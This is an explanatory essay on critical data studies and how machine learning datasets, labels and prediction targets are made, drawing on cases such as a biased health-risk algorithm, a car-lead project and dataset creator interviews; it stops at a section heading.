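# Intervening in How Machine Learning Data Are Made and Analysed: Critical Data Studies in Practice

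## What critical data studies claims about data

Critical data studies is a field that examines how people produce, interpret and use data, and the power relations involved. It got its name in 2014, when geographers and other social scientists were seeking common ground in their doubts about "big data". Its arguments are directly relevant to machine learning, the branch of computing in which a program derives its behaviour from examples instead of rules written by a programmer.

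### Training, testing and labels

Suppose a city wants software that takes a photograph of a sidewalk and reports whether a wheelchair user could get along it. Nobody knows how to write rules for this in terms of pixels, so the city collects 10,000 photographs and pays people, called annotators, to label each one "passable" or "blocked". The photographs and their labels make up a dataset. Engineers then train a model on 8,000 of the labelled photographs, using a procedure that gradually adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs mostly match the labels. The remaining 2,000 photographs are the test set, which the engineers keep out of training so that they can check the model on photographs it wasn't trained on. If its output matches the label on 1,860 of them, the city can report 93% accuracy. If other teams start comparing their own models on the same 2,000 photographs, the test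 set has become a benchmark.

The 93% measures only agreement with the annotators. If the annotators had pedestrians in mind, a model could score well and still send a wheelchair user to a flight of steps. Engineers often call such labels "ground truth". In *Data and its (dis)contents*, a survey of research on machine learning datasets, Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2021) prefer "target labels", since the labels are "neither objective nor necessarily representative of reality". They also borrow a distinction between two ways of defining a task. An intensional definition describes the relation people want between input and output, such as labelling a photograph "passable" when a wheelchair user could get along the sidewalk it shows. An extensional definition is the set of photographs and labels itself. Training uses only the extensional definition, and much of the criticism of datasets concerns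 how it differs from the intensional one.

### From big data to a named field

Critical data studies began as a response to enthusiasm about big data. In 2008 Chris Anderson, the editor of *Wired*, wrote that with enough data "the numbers speak for themselves". danah boyd and Kate Crawford, two social scientists at Microsoft Research, disagreed, first in a symposium paper, *Six Provocations for Big Data* (2011), and then in an article, *Critical Questions for Big Data* (2012). They defined big data as a mixture of technology, analysis and "mythology", the belief that large datasets yield a higher form of knowledge. Size was of little interest to them, since all the tweets on a topic may take up less space than an old census.

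Twitter was their most detailed case. Researchers were using tweets to study moods and political uprisings, and newspapers reported the results as findings about millions of people. But some people ran several accounts, others shared one, and some accounts were bots. Twitter said that 40% of active users signed in only to read. Most researchers also worked from a feed of roughly 10% or 1% of public tweets without knowing how Twitter picked them, so even with a hundred million tweets they could not say what the tweets were a sample of.

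Large datasets also produce false patterns. boyd and Crawford recall a demonstration in which data mining found a strong correlation between the S&P 500 stock index and butter production in Bangladesh. They also raise questions about meaning and power. Phone records may show that workers spend more time with colleagues than with their spouses, but this does not prove that the colleagues matter more to them. People who post in public have not agreed to become research subjects by doing so. And when a company controls access to the data, outsiders cannot check what insiders report.

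In a 2014 post for the journal *Society and Space*, the geographers Craig Dalton and Jim Thatcher asked, *What does a critical data studies look like, and why do we care?* Iliadis and Russo (2016), in *Critical Data Studies*, credit them with the original call for the field and the first explicit reference to it. A few months later Kitchin and Lauriault (2014), in *Towards Critical Data Studies*, built a fuller programme on that call. Dalton and Thatcher thought existing criticism was piecemeal and too ready to judge big data only by whether it worked as a tool. They wanted people to ask "Whose data? On what terms? To what ends?" They also showed how counting loses meaning, since three "likes" on a Facebook status may express strong agreement, sardonic recognition and pity, but the database records them all as likes.

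The slogan associated with critical data studies predates the field's name. In 2005 Geoffrey Bowker, who studies how the sciences keep records, wrote that "raw data is both an oxymoron and a bad idea". *"Raw Data" Is an Oxymoron* (Gitelman, 2013), a collection of essays, made the slogan famous. In the introduction, Lisa Gitelman and Virginia Jackson compare data to photographs. Light forms the picture, but somebody chose where to stand, where to point the camera and when to take the shot. Similarly, before anyone can collect data about something, somebody has to single it out from other events and decide what it is an instance of.

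Gitelman and Jackson concede that hardly anyone would deny this, and they compare "raw data" to "jumbo shrimp", a contradiction in terms that people happily keep using. They also deny that objectivity is bad or mythical. So the claim is weaker than it sounds. It gives no reason to distrust one dataset more than another, which would require knowing which choices went into each.

### Four critiques and what they ask of a dataset builder

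In *Critique and Contribute* (2017), Gina Neff, Tanweer and two co-authors sorted the field's arguments into four critiques and then looked for them in two sets of workplace fieldwork. Two of them spent more than two years inside a data science initiative at an American university, which employed them, and collected 100 interviews and about 2,450 pages of notes. The other two belonged to a team that spent over 313 hours observing three energy modellers, who worked on 18 building projects.

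The critique closest to Bowker's slogan is that data are interpretive. People make judgements when they define categories, "clean" the data and decide which attributes to keep. For instance, one university team used payment-card records to study fairness in public transport and had to consider the riders who paid cash. For the sidewalk dataset, someone has to decide whether a two-centimetre lip at a curb counts as "blocked". The builder can write that decision into the annotators' instructions and ask which streets have no photographs.

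Data also depend on context. An oceanographer whom Neff and colleagues call Rachel was analysing measurements from dozens of expeditions when her results jumped abruptly, and she traced the jump to a single cruise. Nothing in the dataset explained it, but she learned from a researcher who had been on board that the crew had changed an instrument's sensitivity. Nobody had thought the change worth recording because they didn't expect data from different cruises to be combined. Rachel recalibrated the measurements, then worked with the instrument staff so that the system would record and time-stamp such changes automatically.

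Rachel's story supports two views of context that scholars usually oppose. One is that context is a set of facts that can be written down and shared with the data. The other is that context becomes relevant only when somebody tries to do something new, so no description is ever complete. Rachel needed a conversation to find out which fact mattered, but she could then record it as a field. A dataset builder should therefore document what seems relevant and also name someone who will answer questions, which builders tend to forget to do.

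According to the critique about mediation, the instruments, software, forms and meetings that produce data also shape them. The energy modellers, who were helping to design a hospital, used modelling software from the Department of Energy, as most of their profession in the United States does. Its main output was an energy use index for the building. The hospital's owners had chosen an ambitious target for this index, but other signs suggested that they cared more about low construction costs. The design team spent much of its time looking for "hints" about what the owners wanted and turning them into assumptions for the model, so the index depended partly on standard software and partly on guesses about a client. Neff and colleagues insist that this is ordinary engineering, not bad engineering. In the sidewalk project, a builder who looks only at the finished labels will not find out that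 parked cars hide curbs from a camera on the roof of a van, or that a labelling page with two buttons gives labellers no way to record "passable with help".

Finally, data carry values. A team building a route planner for wheelchair users wanted to use OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers edit. OpenStreetMap recorded sidewalks only as attributes of streets, so the planner could not plot a route along them. To change this standard, the team interviewed wheelchair users, read hundreds of pages of old discussions and took a proposal to the mapping community. Some mappers worried that separate sidewalks would spoil turn-by-turn directions for everyone else. Only some wheelchair users cared about curb cuts. The team also realised it had not considered people with impaired vision. A couple of members resented "just talking" and wanted to get back to writing code, but these discussions settled whose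 needs the map would serve. Anyone who designs the columns of a dataset also decides whose needs it will serve, usually with less discussion.

This fieldwork shows that the four critiques describe things that happen on real projects, but not how often they happen. Neff and colleagues picked a few episodes from a very large record, the teams had a lot of autonomy, and the university projects in particular were far from any profit motive. The researchers doubt that the OpenStreetMap team was typical. They also did not compare a reflective team's data with a careless team's, so the belief that reflection produces better data rests here on plausible stories.

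### The critique reaches machine learning

By 2021 machine learning researchers had published enough criticism of their own datasets to fill a survey. The survey, by Paullada and colleagues at the University of Washington, Google Research and the Mozilla Foundation, opens its discussion of dataset design with Bowker's sentence and cites boyd and Crawford, so it clearly draws on critical data studies. Machine learning researchers can also sometimes test the critique by experiment.

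Critical data studies claims that labels contain interpretation. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to develop much of modern image recognition, provides an example. Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt it by following the original documented procedure, but their dataset had different statistical properties. They traced most of the difference to the step that combines several annotators' answers into one label. When they changed how much agreement a label needed, they got a vastly different dataset.

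Other experiments test whether a dataset measures the ability it appears to measure. Researchers remove the part of each example needed for the answer and train a model on what is left. The model should do no better than guessing. On several well-known tests of reading and argument, models still did quite well, often because certain words, such as negations, were more common with one label than another. The survey describes a similar fault in medicine, where models detected pneumonia in chest X-rays by picking up marks specific to the hospital.

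A dataset can also make an unsound task look feasible. One research group trained a model to predict sexual orientation from dating-profile photographs. A later audit found that the model had learned stereotypical choices of grooming and self-presentation. A 2020 competition called for systems that would use short German texts to rank students by IQ scores and grades. In both cases, a score above chance seemed to justify the task.

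After Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen found slurs among ImageNet's labels for people, its maintainers removed a large part of the dataset. An audit by Abeba Birhane and Vinay Prabhu led to the complete withdrawal of another dataset, TinyImages. But Paullada and colleagues argued that making datasets more representative or more difficult does not change the habits that produced them, and that a field that works this way will keep finding and fixing flaws indefinitely. Their survey gathers critical studies, most of them on image and language benchmarks from the previous decade, so it does not reliably show how common each fault is.

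### What "site of intervention" asserts

Anyone who calls data a site of intervention is claiming that people make choices about data, that these choices affect outcomes, and that someone can change them. A project can fail if any one of these claims is false.

Sometimes people are troubled by a feature of a dataset that its makers did not choose. If the city's oldest district has more broken sidewalks, a careful dataset will contain more "blocked" photographs from that district, and the remedy is to repair the sidewalks.

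Sometimes changing a choice made in building a dataset does not help. The annotators might argue for a month about curb lips, relabel several hundred photographs, and find that the retrained model makes the same mistakes. A deliberate repair can also fail. Paullada and colleagues describe a dataset of questions about images that researchers had rearranged to stop models from relying on shortcuts. Others then found that randomly generated answers did well on it. Recht's result shows that a labelling rule can change a dataset, but only an experiment can show whether the changed dataset would change a model in the way someone hoped.

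Sometimes the people who work with data can see an error but cannot correct it. Fahimi, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *In/visibilities in Data Studies*, report on a European credit agency whose staff could edit every personal detail in the database except gender. For decades nobody treated this as a problem. After public debate and a law that introduced a third gender option, the staff added a comment function so that they could note the correct entry. The scoring algorithm could not process comments, so it kept using the original entry until the agency brought in a new IT system.

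The power to change data often lies outside the organisation that holds them. The same chapter describes Open Payments, a public record of what American drug and device companies pay to clinicians. Until 2020, the rules required companies to report only payments made to physicians and teaching hospitals. An analyst looking for payments to nurse practitioners in those years would find none, and cleaning the data could not supply the missing records.

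The 2020 American census is a far larger case. *Data Are Made, Not Found* (boyd, 2026) draws on observing and interviewing hundreds of the civil servants who produced the count while political forces squeezed the budget, micromanaged the schedule and attacked the statisticians' methods. Palfrey (2026), in *danah boyd, Data Are Made, Not Found*, quotes a passage in which these officials make consequential choices while "politicians and advocates quietly configure what they are able to do".

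Researchers can lose all control of a dataset once they release it. Duke University researchers took down a dataset of campus surveillance footage in June 2019, but Paullada and colleagues note that others kept downloading copies and publishing work based on them.

### Joining projects or refusing them

Critics disagree about how to respond to these problems. Neff and colleagues want critics to work with data scientists. They had met few of the unreflective data scientists described in some critical writing, and concluded that good intentions were more common than organisations that would support them. On the energy project, the ethnographer became a sounding board for disputes within the team. At the university, the ethnographers started regular meetings between data scientists, librarians and social scientists, which participants said filled a void. This suggests that people welcomed the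 help, but does not yet show that it improved the data. Dalton and Thatcher reached a similar position for more political reasons. They point out that maps long served empires, but that indigenous groups and social movements have also made maps to oppose those in power. They hoped people would use "counter-data" in the same way, and thought that rejecting big data entirely would waste that chance.

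Critics can join a project only if they are invited, and those who do join probably see a flattering selection of projects. Itzelle Medina Perea, who contributed to Fahimi and colleagues' chapter, tried between 2018 and 2020 to follow British patient records to the universities and drug companies that reuse them. The universities took part, but repeated attempts to reach privately controlled sites failed.

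A harder objection is that some projects do not deserve improvement. The survey by Paullada and colleagues quotes advice to anyone assessing whether a task is solvable: "should it be solved? And if so, should it be solved by AI?" Bender, who co-wrote the survey, has since gone further. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and was a marketing term from the start. On this account, the term gives software that supposedly recognises criminals by their faces the credibility of protein-structure prediction. The argument is weaker for current language models, because a single system handles many unrelated tasks, but it is right about the software for recognising criminals.

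boyd has lately criticised both the industry and its critics. In an interview recorded in November 2024, boyd and Doyuran (2025), in *A Sociology of Dragons*, discuss what criticism of AI is for. "A critical eye does not just mean: tear down the current system," boyd says, and compares the work to a Rubik's cube, which nobody solves by lining up one face. boyd's complaint about fellow scholars is that many have become as deterministic as the technology companies, and so help to spread the idea that AI is inevitable. The alternative on offer is modest: look at the system from several positions, try to move it slightly, and expect that the attempt may backfire. The interview contains no test for when to walk away.

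Beresford, Muis and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Practitioner interventions in data power* that their own interventions are in tension with those of the practitioners they write about, and wonder whether critical data studies is itself a kind of data work. If it is, critics' categories and omissions are open to the same questions that critics ask about datasets.

Joining a project makes sense only if its task is worth doing. The route planner for wheelchair users was worth building, and its makers asked people who use mobility devices what information would help them get around the city. A contributor cannot improve a dataset for predicting sexual orientation from faces, and a more balanced set of photographs would only make it look respectable. Contributors therefore need to decide whether to refuse before anyone collects data.

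## Setting the problem and the quantity to predict

Before anyone collects data, a project usually has only an aim that is too vague for a model to learn. An employer may want to hire good salespeople, but must first decide how to measure "good". That measure becomes the target variable, the quantity or category that the model will learn to predict. Sales figures are an obvious candidate because the company already records them, but they are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the employer wants to know. An employer who relies on them will rate a salesperson who has a poor territory, or who spends afternoons helping colleagues, lower than most people would.

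*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) explains how this choice can disadvantage some groups even if the modelling is faultless. One group may have less of whatever the employer picks. The available data may also predict the target less well for some people than for others. The hardest fault to detect is a target that is measured less accurately for one group. Arrests, for example, are a racially biased record of crime. Test data are usually labelled in the same way as training data, so a model that predicted arrests perfectly would score 100% however badly arrests reflected crime.

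### How one company defined a good lead

One of the two authors spent six months of 2017 working as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company, and collected more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of notes. The article follows a project at a subsidiary, under the pseudonym CarCorp, that gathers the details of people with poor credit who want a car loan. CarCorp sells those details to car dealers, who refer to each person as a "lead". A project manager wanted to "improve the quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

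The staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some looked at the person's salary, others at whether the dealer had the right car in stock. But they agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, which they took to mean that the dealer could arrange a loan. Dealers had different rules about loans, so the target became whether a particular dealer would finance a particular person, and the data science task was to match people with dealers.

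CarCorp did not have the data for this. It processed close to two million leads in 2017, but few dealers told it which ones they had approved, since they had little to gain by doing so. The team turned to credit scores, which strongly influence dealers' decisions. American law kept CarCorp from getting exact scores without each person's consent, so it had only approximate ranges, and those for only about a tenth of its leads. The team hoped to predict the rest, but the ranges came from different suppliers and overlapped. For example, one supplier might use 476–525 and another 451–500. The business analysts then said that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chance of a loan, a belief based on market analysis and partly on word of mouth. The model therefore needed only two categories, above 500 and below.

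"Good lead" had turned into "credit score above 500" in four steps, each sensible given the one before. The approach still failed because too many people had scores between 476 and 525, just below or above the cut-off, and the models sorted them at best slightly better than chance. Free tax data did not help. The data scientist could not tell whether commercial credit data would help unless the company bought them first, and it decided not to. Two months later, the company halted the project.

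The choice of target would also have affected borrowers. Matching would have given most people a chance with some dealer, but it would have copied any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions. With the cut-off at 500, dealers might have seen customers they used to pass over, but they would not have seen anyone below 500, including people whom some dealer might have accepted. Passi and Barocas do not think either version is clearly fairer. Nobody on the project discussed this, and the target changed because of what data were available, what they cost and what the models could do. Passi and Barocas chose this project because the work of formulating the problem was easy to see in it. CarCorp never put a model into use, so the effects on borrowers are inferred, not observed.

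### Cost as a proxy for illness

A health-care case provides the measurements that the CarCorp case could not. American health systems run programmes that offer patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to score patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a widely used tool with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at an academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

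The aim was to find the patients who would benefit most. Health systems assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs, and the software's makers measured need by cost. The software used the previous year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict the target variable, a patient's total medical spending in the following year.

It predicted spending about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients at the 97th percentile had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, and White patients with the same score had 3.8. The researchers' test for bias can be written in one line. If R is the risk score and Y is an outcome, the score is unbiased when the average outcome at each score is the same for both groups:

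E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

This roughly held when Y was cost and failed when Y was illness.

The explanation is that less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. The difference is $1,801 per year for patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients may still struggle to reach a clinic or take time off work. Trust and doctors' attitudes probably matter too. In one randomised trial, Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black. Because the score predicted cost, a seriously ill Black patient tended to get the same score as a healthier White patient, and predicting cost more accurately would not have helped.

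A count of chronic conditions may have a similar flaw, because people who seldom see a doctor get fewer diagnoses. If so, the count probably understates the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues also compared blood pressure readings and laboratory results, and these too showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

The researchers then trained three models of their own on the same data, changing only the target. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

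| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the selected group, which still accounted for almost as much avoidable cost. These programmes work mainly by preventing crises that put people in hospital, so total spending is an odd choice even on financial grounds, although an insurer who cared only about total spending would prefer the first row.

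The article's abstract gives a larger increase, from 17.7% to 46.5%. This comes from a simulation, but people can easily mistake it for the result of changing the target. In the simulation, the researchers kept replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. None of the retrained models reached 46.5%.

Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, a difference that chance could easily explain.

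The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and found the same problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer together kept the inputs and the training process but changed the target to an index that combined health with cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This is strong evidence that the target caused most of the gap, since little else had changed. Because the test used stored records, it provides weaker evidence about patients' care. In 2019 the researchers and the manufacturer hoped to put improvements into a future version, but that does not establish that any hospital now uses a different target.

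A team may be able to catch such a mistake with a small sample of data. In 2025, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a measure called AEquity on health-care claims data, using the same three candidate targets. A racially balanced sample of 1,024 records, 3% of the data, was enough to identify the least biased target. A team could run this check before paying for a full dataset, but it can only compare outcomes that somebody has already recorded.

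### Tasks with an unsound premise

The hospital could have chosen a better quantity to predict, but for some tasks no change of target would help. The best-known example is Wang and Kosinski's attempt to infer sexual orientation from photographs of faces. They used a face-recognition network to turn each photograph into 4,096 numbers, then looked for patterns that separated gay from straight people. According to *The Profiling Potential of Computer Vision and the Challenge of Computational Empiricism* (2019), they concluded that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than people can perceive, and afterwards justified the result with a theory about prenatal hormones. The later audit mentioned earlier pointed to grooming and self-presentation instead.

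*A Replication Study* (2019) collected new photographs from dating sites and again found that models could predict sexual orientation from them. The site users had not stated their orientation for research, so the study inferred it from each person's gender and the gender they were looking for. Because the replication used the same sort of photograph and a similar proxy to the original study, it mostly confirms that the two sets of pictures differ in some way.

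A dataset can make almost any task of this kind look feasible. Someone sorts photographs of faces into two folders named after a trait. A model trained on them picks up whatever distinguishes the folders, which might be haircuts, lighting or camera angle. The builder then tests the model on photographs held back from the same folders, where the same differences appear, so it scores above 50%. Because of the folder names, this result looks like a discovery about faces.

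*Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) did something close to this with AI-generated faces. The researchers asked image models from Google and OpenAI to make each of 1,002 faces look "gay" and, separately, "straight". Classifiers could tell the two sets apart with 83% to 88% accuracy, but did no better than chance when both sets came from the same instruction. Because the faces belonged to no real people, the classifiers could detect only the image models' stereotypes of how gay and straight people look. The same models nearly always refused when the researchers asked them directly to judge a person's orientation from a picture. The experiment shows that high accuracy is not evidence that real photographs contain anything beyond stereotypes, though it does not prove that they contain only stereotypes.

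Showing that such a system does not work is also an incomplete argument against building it, because a system that worked would be more dangerous than one that failed in countries where sex between people of the same sex is a crime. Datta and colleagues note that there are 66 such countries.

The German competition to rank students by IQ scores and grades, using short texts from an aptitude test, had a subtler fault. In its call for entries, the University of Hamburg's *GermEval 2020 Shared Task* argued that school grades are a disputed predictor of academic development and that features of a student's writing might do better. That idea was reasonable to investigate, but the competition's target could not test it. Grades were part of the ranking, so a perfect entry would have reproduced a ranking based partly on the measure the organisers doubted. To test their idea, they needed to record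 how the students did later.

According to Paullada and colleagues, Emily Bender objected that the task implied that short answers contain enough information to predict a person's IQ, and that IQ is a valid and relevant measure. The organisers, Johannssen, Biemann and Scheffer (2020), responded that IQ tests are among the most valid measures in psychology, while acknowledging a debate about racial and socioeconomic bias. Even if IQ tests are valid, that does not show that a few sentences can replace one.

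Evaluation rarely catches these problems. *About Face* (2021), a survey of how researchers test facial recognition, found that researchers seldom question tasks such as predicting criminality or "hireability" from a face. By the time they test a system, someone has already built the dataset and accepted the task's premise.

### Problems that surface years later

Ordinary projects also go wrong at this stage, and their teams may not find out until the system is in use. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 practitioners in mid-2020: 23 in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa (mostly Nigeria). The practitioners worked on problems with serious consequences, such as cancer detection, credit and wildlife protection. In a given project, 92% had experienced at least one data cascade, a chain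 of later failures that begins with an early problem in the data, and 45.3% had experienced two or more.

The most common cause (affecting 54.7% of practitioners) was that the physical world was messier than the training data. Teams trained models on clean images, but in use, rain moved the cameras or a drop of oil on a lens looked like cancer. The second most common was a lack of expertise in the subject (43.4%). A team in India built a model to predict where poachers would strike, but the patrollers who had to use it said the locations were wrong. Most attacks were missing from the data, so the model had learned to predict where poaching was recorded. Similarly, a practitioner in insurance estimated that 10–15% of the past decisions in the company's training data were mistaken.

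Conflicting rewards affected 32.1%. Nurses, farmers and patrollers often had to collect data on top of their normal jobs, and one Indian health worker lost interest after careful work brought no increase in pay. The remaining cause was poor documentation between organisations (20.8%), which led one robotics project to lose four months of medical data.

Cascades that began with the physical world took the longest to appear, sometimes two or three years, and nearly always appeared after the system had gone into production. Until then, teams mostly tracked metrics such as accuracy, which measure how well a model fits its data. Accuracy can therefore be very high even when the data leave out most of the poaching.

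These figures come from interviews. Practitioners can reliably report what they noticed, when they noticed it and what their employers rewarded, but they are less reliable about causes. Someone who knows that a project failed will look for a reason, and in an interview about data quality is likely to blame the data. Sambasivan and colleagues did not observe the teams, and they had no comparison group of projects that took more care over data. They found participants partly through professional networks and personal contacts. The 92% is therefore the share of these participants who described a cascade, and it is weak evidence of how many AI projects fail because of their data. The researchers' view that most cascades were avoidable is plausible, but nobody tested it. Comparisons between regions are even less reliable because the groups were small. Conflicting rewards affected eight people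 in the African group (57.1%) and two in the American one (12.5%).

Recent interview studies have similar findings. All 15 participants in *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) raised problems with data accuracy, and data quality often came second to model development. Wang, Groth and colleagues (2026), in *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, interviewed 14 practitioners in the European Union, where the law now sets data quality requirements. One engineer's team mapped the origins of its data only "when something goes wrong".

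Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, interviewed 16 people at nine organisations, more than half of them in the car industry, and found that defects still spread through mature development teams. One interviewee complained of data "not created for how we use it". Another raised a problem with the target variable in self-driving cars. When a model learns from recordings of human drivers, the drivers' actions are used as examples of good driving, so someone has to judge whether they drove well.

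The agreement between these studies makes it more likely that the experience is common. It adds little support to the causal claim, because they all used the same method and share its weaknesses. Gopinath and colleagues say that the causal links they draw are interpretations. Better evidence would come from following projects from the start, or from changing one decision and measuring the effect, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the prediction target.

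### Questions to answer before gathering data

A team can change its target cheaply before it has paid for any data. For the city that wants to label photographs of sidewalks, the useful questions would be these:

- Who will act on the prediction, and how? If the city uses it to plan repairs, a wrong "passable" delays some work. In a route planner, the same mistake can leave a wheelchair user stranded.
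- What would the team measure if it could measure anything? Here it would be whether wheelchair users completed their journeys. The team should write this down next to the proxy, an annotator's opinion of a photograph, along with every assumption that connects the two.
- For whom is the proxy likely to be wrong? Suppose the city decided to predict complaints about sidewalks instead. Districts where people had given up complaining would seem to have good ones.
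- What evidence from outside the dataset could prove the target wrong? More photographs with the same kind of label will not do it. The city could ask wheelchair users to try 50 of the streets.
- Who knows enough to object, and can they still change the plan? The patrollers in India knew where the poaching was, but the team learned this from them only after it had deployed the model.
- Should anyone build this at all? The team needs some reason, independent of the dataset, to believe that the input contains the answer. It should also ask whether it would want the system to exist if it worked perfectly. If the answer to either is no, it should stop. If it goes ahead, it should agree in advance what would make it stop later, and include reasons other than poor accuracy. CarCorp gave up because its model could not find the people with scores below 500. Had the model worked, the company could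 have started hiding them from dealers without anyone having asked whether it should.

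## Collecting and selecting data

Once a team knows what it wants to predict, it needs examples. The city with the sidewalk project could reuse records it already holds, such as complaints and repair orders. It could scrape the web, using a program to copy photographs from public pages. It could also buy street images from a mapping company or pay wheelchair users to photograph their own routes. Teams often choose by price, but the choice also affects who appears in the data, whether those people agreed to be included, and what the team can change later.

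| Source | Cost | Coverage | Consent | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing records | Low, though working out what they mean takes time | People who used the service in the way it recorded | People agreed to use a service, seldom to research | The record-keeper has already chosen what to record |
| Web scraping | Very low per item, but large collections need expensive computers | People and things that appear online | Usually none, though some creators remove data on request | Little over the contents, and none over copies after release |
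| Purchase | The seller's fee | Whatever the seller has | Varies, and rarely includes a right to withdraw | Limited, unless the buyer commissions new data |
| Recruited participants | Usually the highest | People the team can reach and persuade | Explicit, and the team can make it revocable | The team writes the instructions and can ask for more |

These sources overlap in practice. For example, a company may hire vendors to recruit participants, and so buy data and obtain consent at the same time.

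### Records made for another purpose

Existing records are attractive because somebody has already paid to collect them. Neff and colleagues observed a university team studying fairness in public transport. The team used payment-card records, which the transit agency had kept to monitor riders' balances and its own performance. One researcher complained that the system "was designed as a payment system, not a data system". It counted only riders who tapped a card. The team realised that riders who paid cash might be more likely to have low incomes, but it did not know how closely card users resembled the city's population. It aimed to tell transit agencies who was missing from the records, which one researcher called "making the data less terrible".

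Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people ride the buses and 300 of them have low incomes. Of these 300, 40% pay cash, compared with 10% of the other 700. The card data then cover 180 low-income riders and 630 others. Low-income riders make up 30% of all riders but only 22% (180 of 810) of those in the card data.

An analyst can correct this by reweighting, which means letting each card user stand for more than one rider. The weight is 1 divided by the proportion of the person's group who pay by card:

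Low-income riders: 1 / 0.6 = 1.67, and 180 × 1.67 = 300

Other riders: 1 / 0.9 = 1.11, and 630 × 1.11 = 700

Low-income riders are again 300 out of 1,000. But the analyst has to know which card users have low incomes, and either how many people in each group pay by card or each group's share of all riders. Payment records are unlikely to contain any of this. The agency would have to survey riders, including those who pay cash, and either find out card users' incomes or guess them from where they board.

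Even with perfect weights, reweighting is accurate only if cash riders travel like card users with similar incomes. Suppose the 180 low-income card users average 8 trips a week, while the 120 low-income riders who pay cash average 12. The true average for low-income riders is 9.6 trips, but the reweighted data still give 8, because reweighting only counts the 180 card users' trips more heavily. If everyone on a route paid cash, there would be no records from that route to reweight. Surveying a few hundred passengers at bus stops would probably be a better use of the agency's money than refining the weights.

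### What dataset creators say about their work

Scraping can produce far more data than most organisations hold in their records. For *The social construction of datasets*, Orr and Crawford (2024) interviewed 18 people who had built influential machine learning datasets, some by scraping and others by filming volunteers or paying people to write examples. The interviews took place in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released.

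Many of the creators had started by asking how much data they could get. Some believed that bad examples would have little effect in a large enough dataset. But size also kept them from checking the data. One creator of C4, a cleaned-up collection of web pages, said that a dataset eventually becomes too large to audit by hand. Creators often found harmful content only after release. An engineer at Common Crawl, which regularly copies a large part of the web, spent the available time improving the next crawl instead of correcting old ones, which people still use.

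Money and time ran short even at well-known projects. Common Crawl had only one person with the skills to collect and prepare its data. A team filming people assembling IKEA furniture wanted equal numbers of men and women but recruited mostly from its own computer science department, and only a quarter of the participants were women. The team could not afford to continue, so it kept the data it had. An existing model for detecting body positions performed worse on the women in the dataset than on the men.

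Researchers at companies have trouble getting data too. The creator of a public collection of Amazon reviews received questions from people at Amazon, who were probably using it while they waited for permission to use the company's own records.

Dataset creators took shortcuts under this pressure. TweetEval's creators built a set of tests from earlier datasets and did not check most of those datasets for bias because they had already been published. C4's creators filtered out pages using someone else's list of obscene words, since editing the list would have meant defending their own view of what was obscene.

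Nobody was clearly accountable for the result. Creators deferred to company lawyers, who told some of them to publish links to images instead of the images. People could then remove a picture by taking it down, but this did not affect copies that others had already downloaded. Google's lawyers let the C4 team publish instructions for building the dataset, but not the dataset. Creators also held users responsible for obeying the terms of use, but admitted they could not enforce them.

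The creators of YFCC100M, a collection of images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, relied on Creative Commons licences, which photographers use to let others reuse their pictures. Such a licence deals with copyright and does not show that the photographer expected the picture to be used to train a model, let alone that the people in it agreed to this. Other researchers later used YFCC100M to build MegaFace, a dataset for improving facial recognition.

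Only two of the 18 dataset creators interviewed worked for private companies when they built their datasets, so the interviews provide little information about commercial practice. The creators also had reason to present their compromises as unavoidable, but their admissions are more convincing because they gained nothing by making them. For example, the creator of the Amazon reviews collection said that the dataset might never have been made if privacy and consent had been given more thought.

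A larger sample of published papers shows similar priorities. In *Do Datasets Have Politics?*, Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna (2021) analysed 114 publications from 1994 to 2020 that describe 113 computer vision datasets. From the 487 datasets they found, they selected the 13 with more than 4,000 citations and a random sample of 100 others. They concluded that dataset creators valued efficiency over care, universality over context, impartiality over positionality (how people's social position shapes what they notice and how they judge it), and work on models over work on data.

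Of the 100 datasets that contained people, only five came with any mention of an ethics review, and five with any mention of privacy. Because people were reluctant to share photographs of their faces before and after plastic surgery, one team scraped them from the web. By contrast, the makers of a dataset of children's facial expressions got consent from the parents and submitted their plans for ethics review.

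A paper that does not mention an ethics review may still have had one, so the count of five is a better measure of what papers reported than of what researchers did. The four values are also an interpretation. The researchers, who all worked at Google at the time, divided the papers among themselves and cross-checked samples, but did not calculate a formal measure of agreement. They published their coding, so others can check the counts.

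### Seven recommendations from the same interviews

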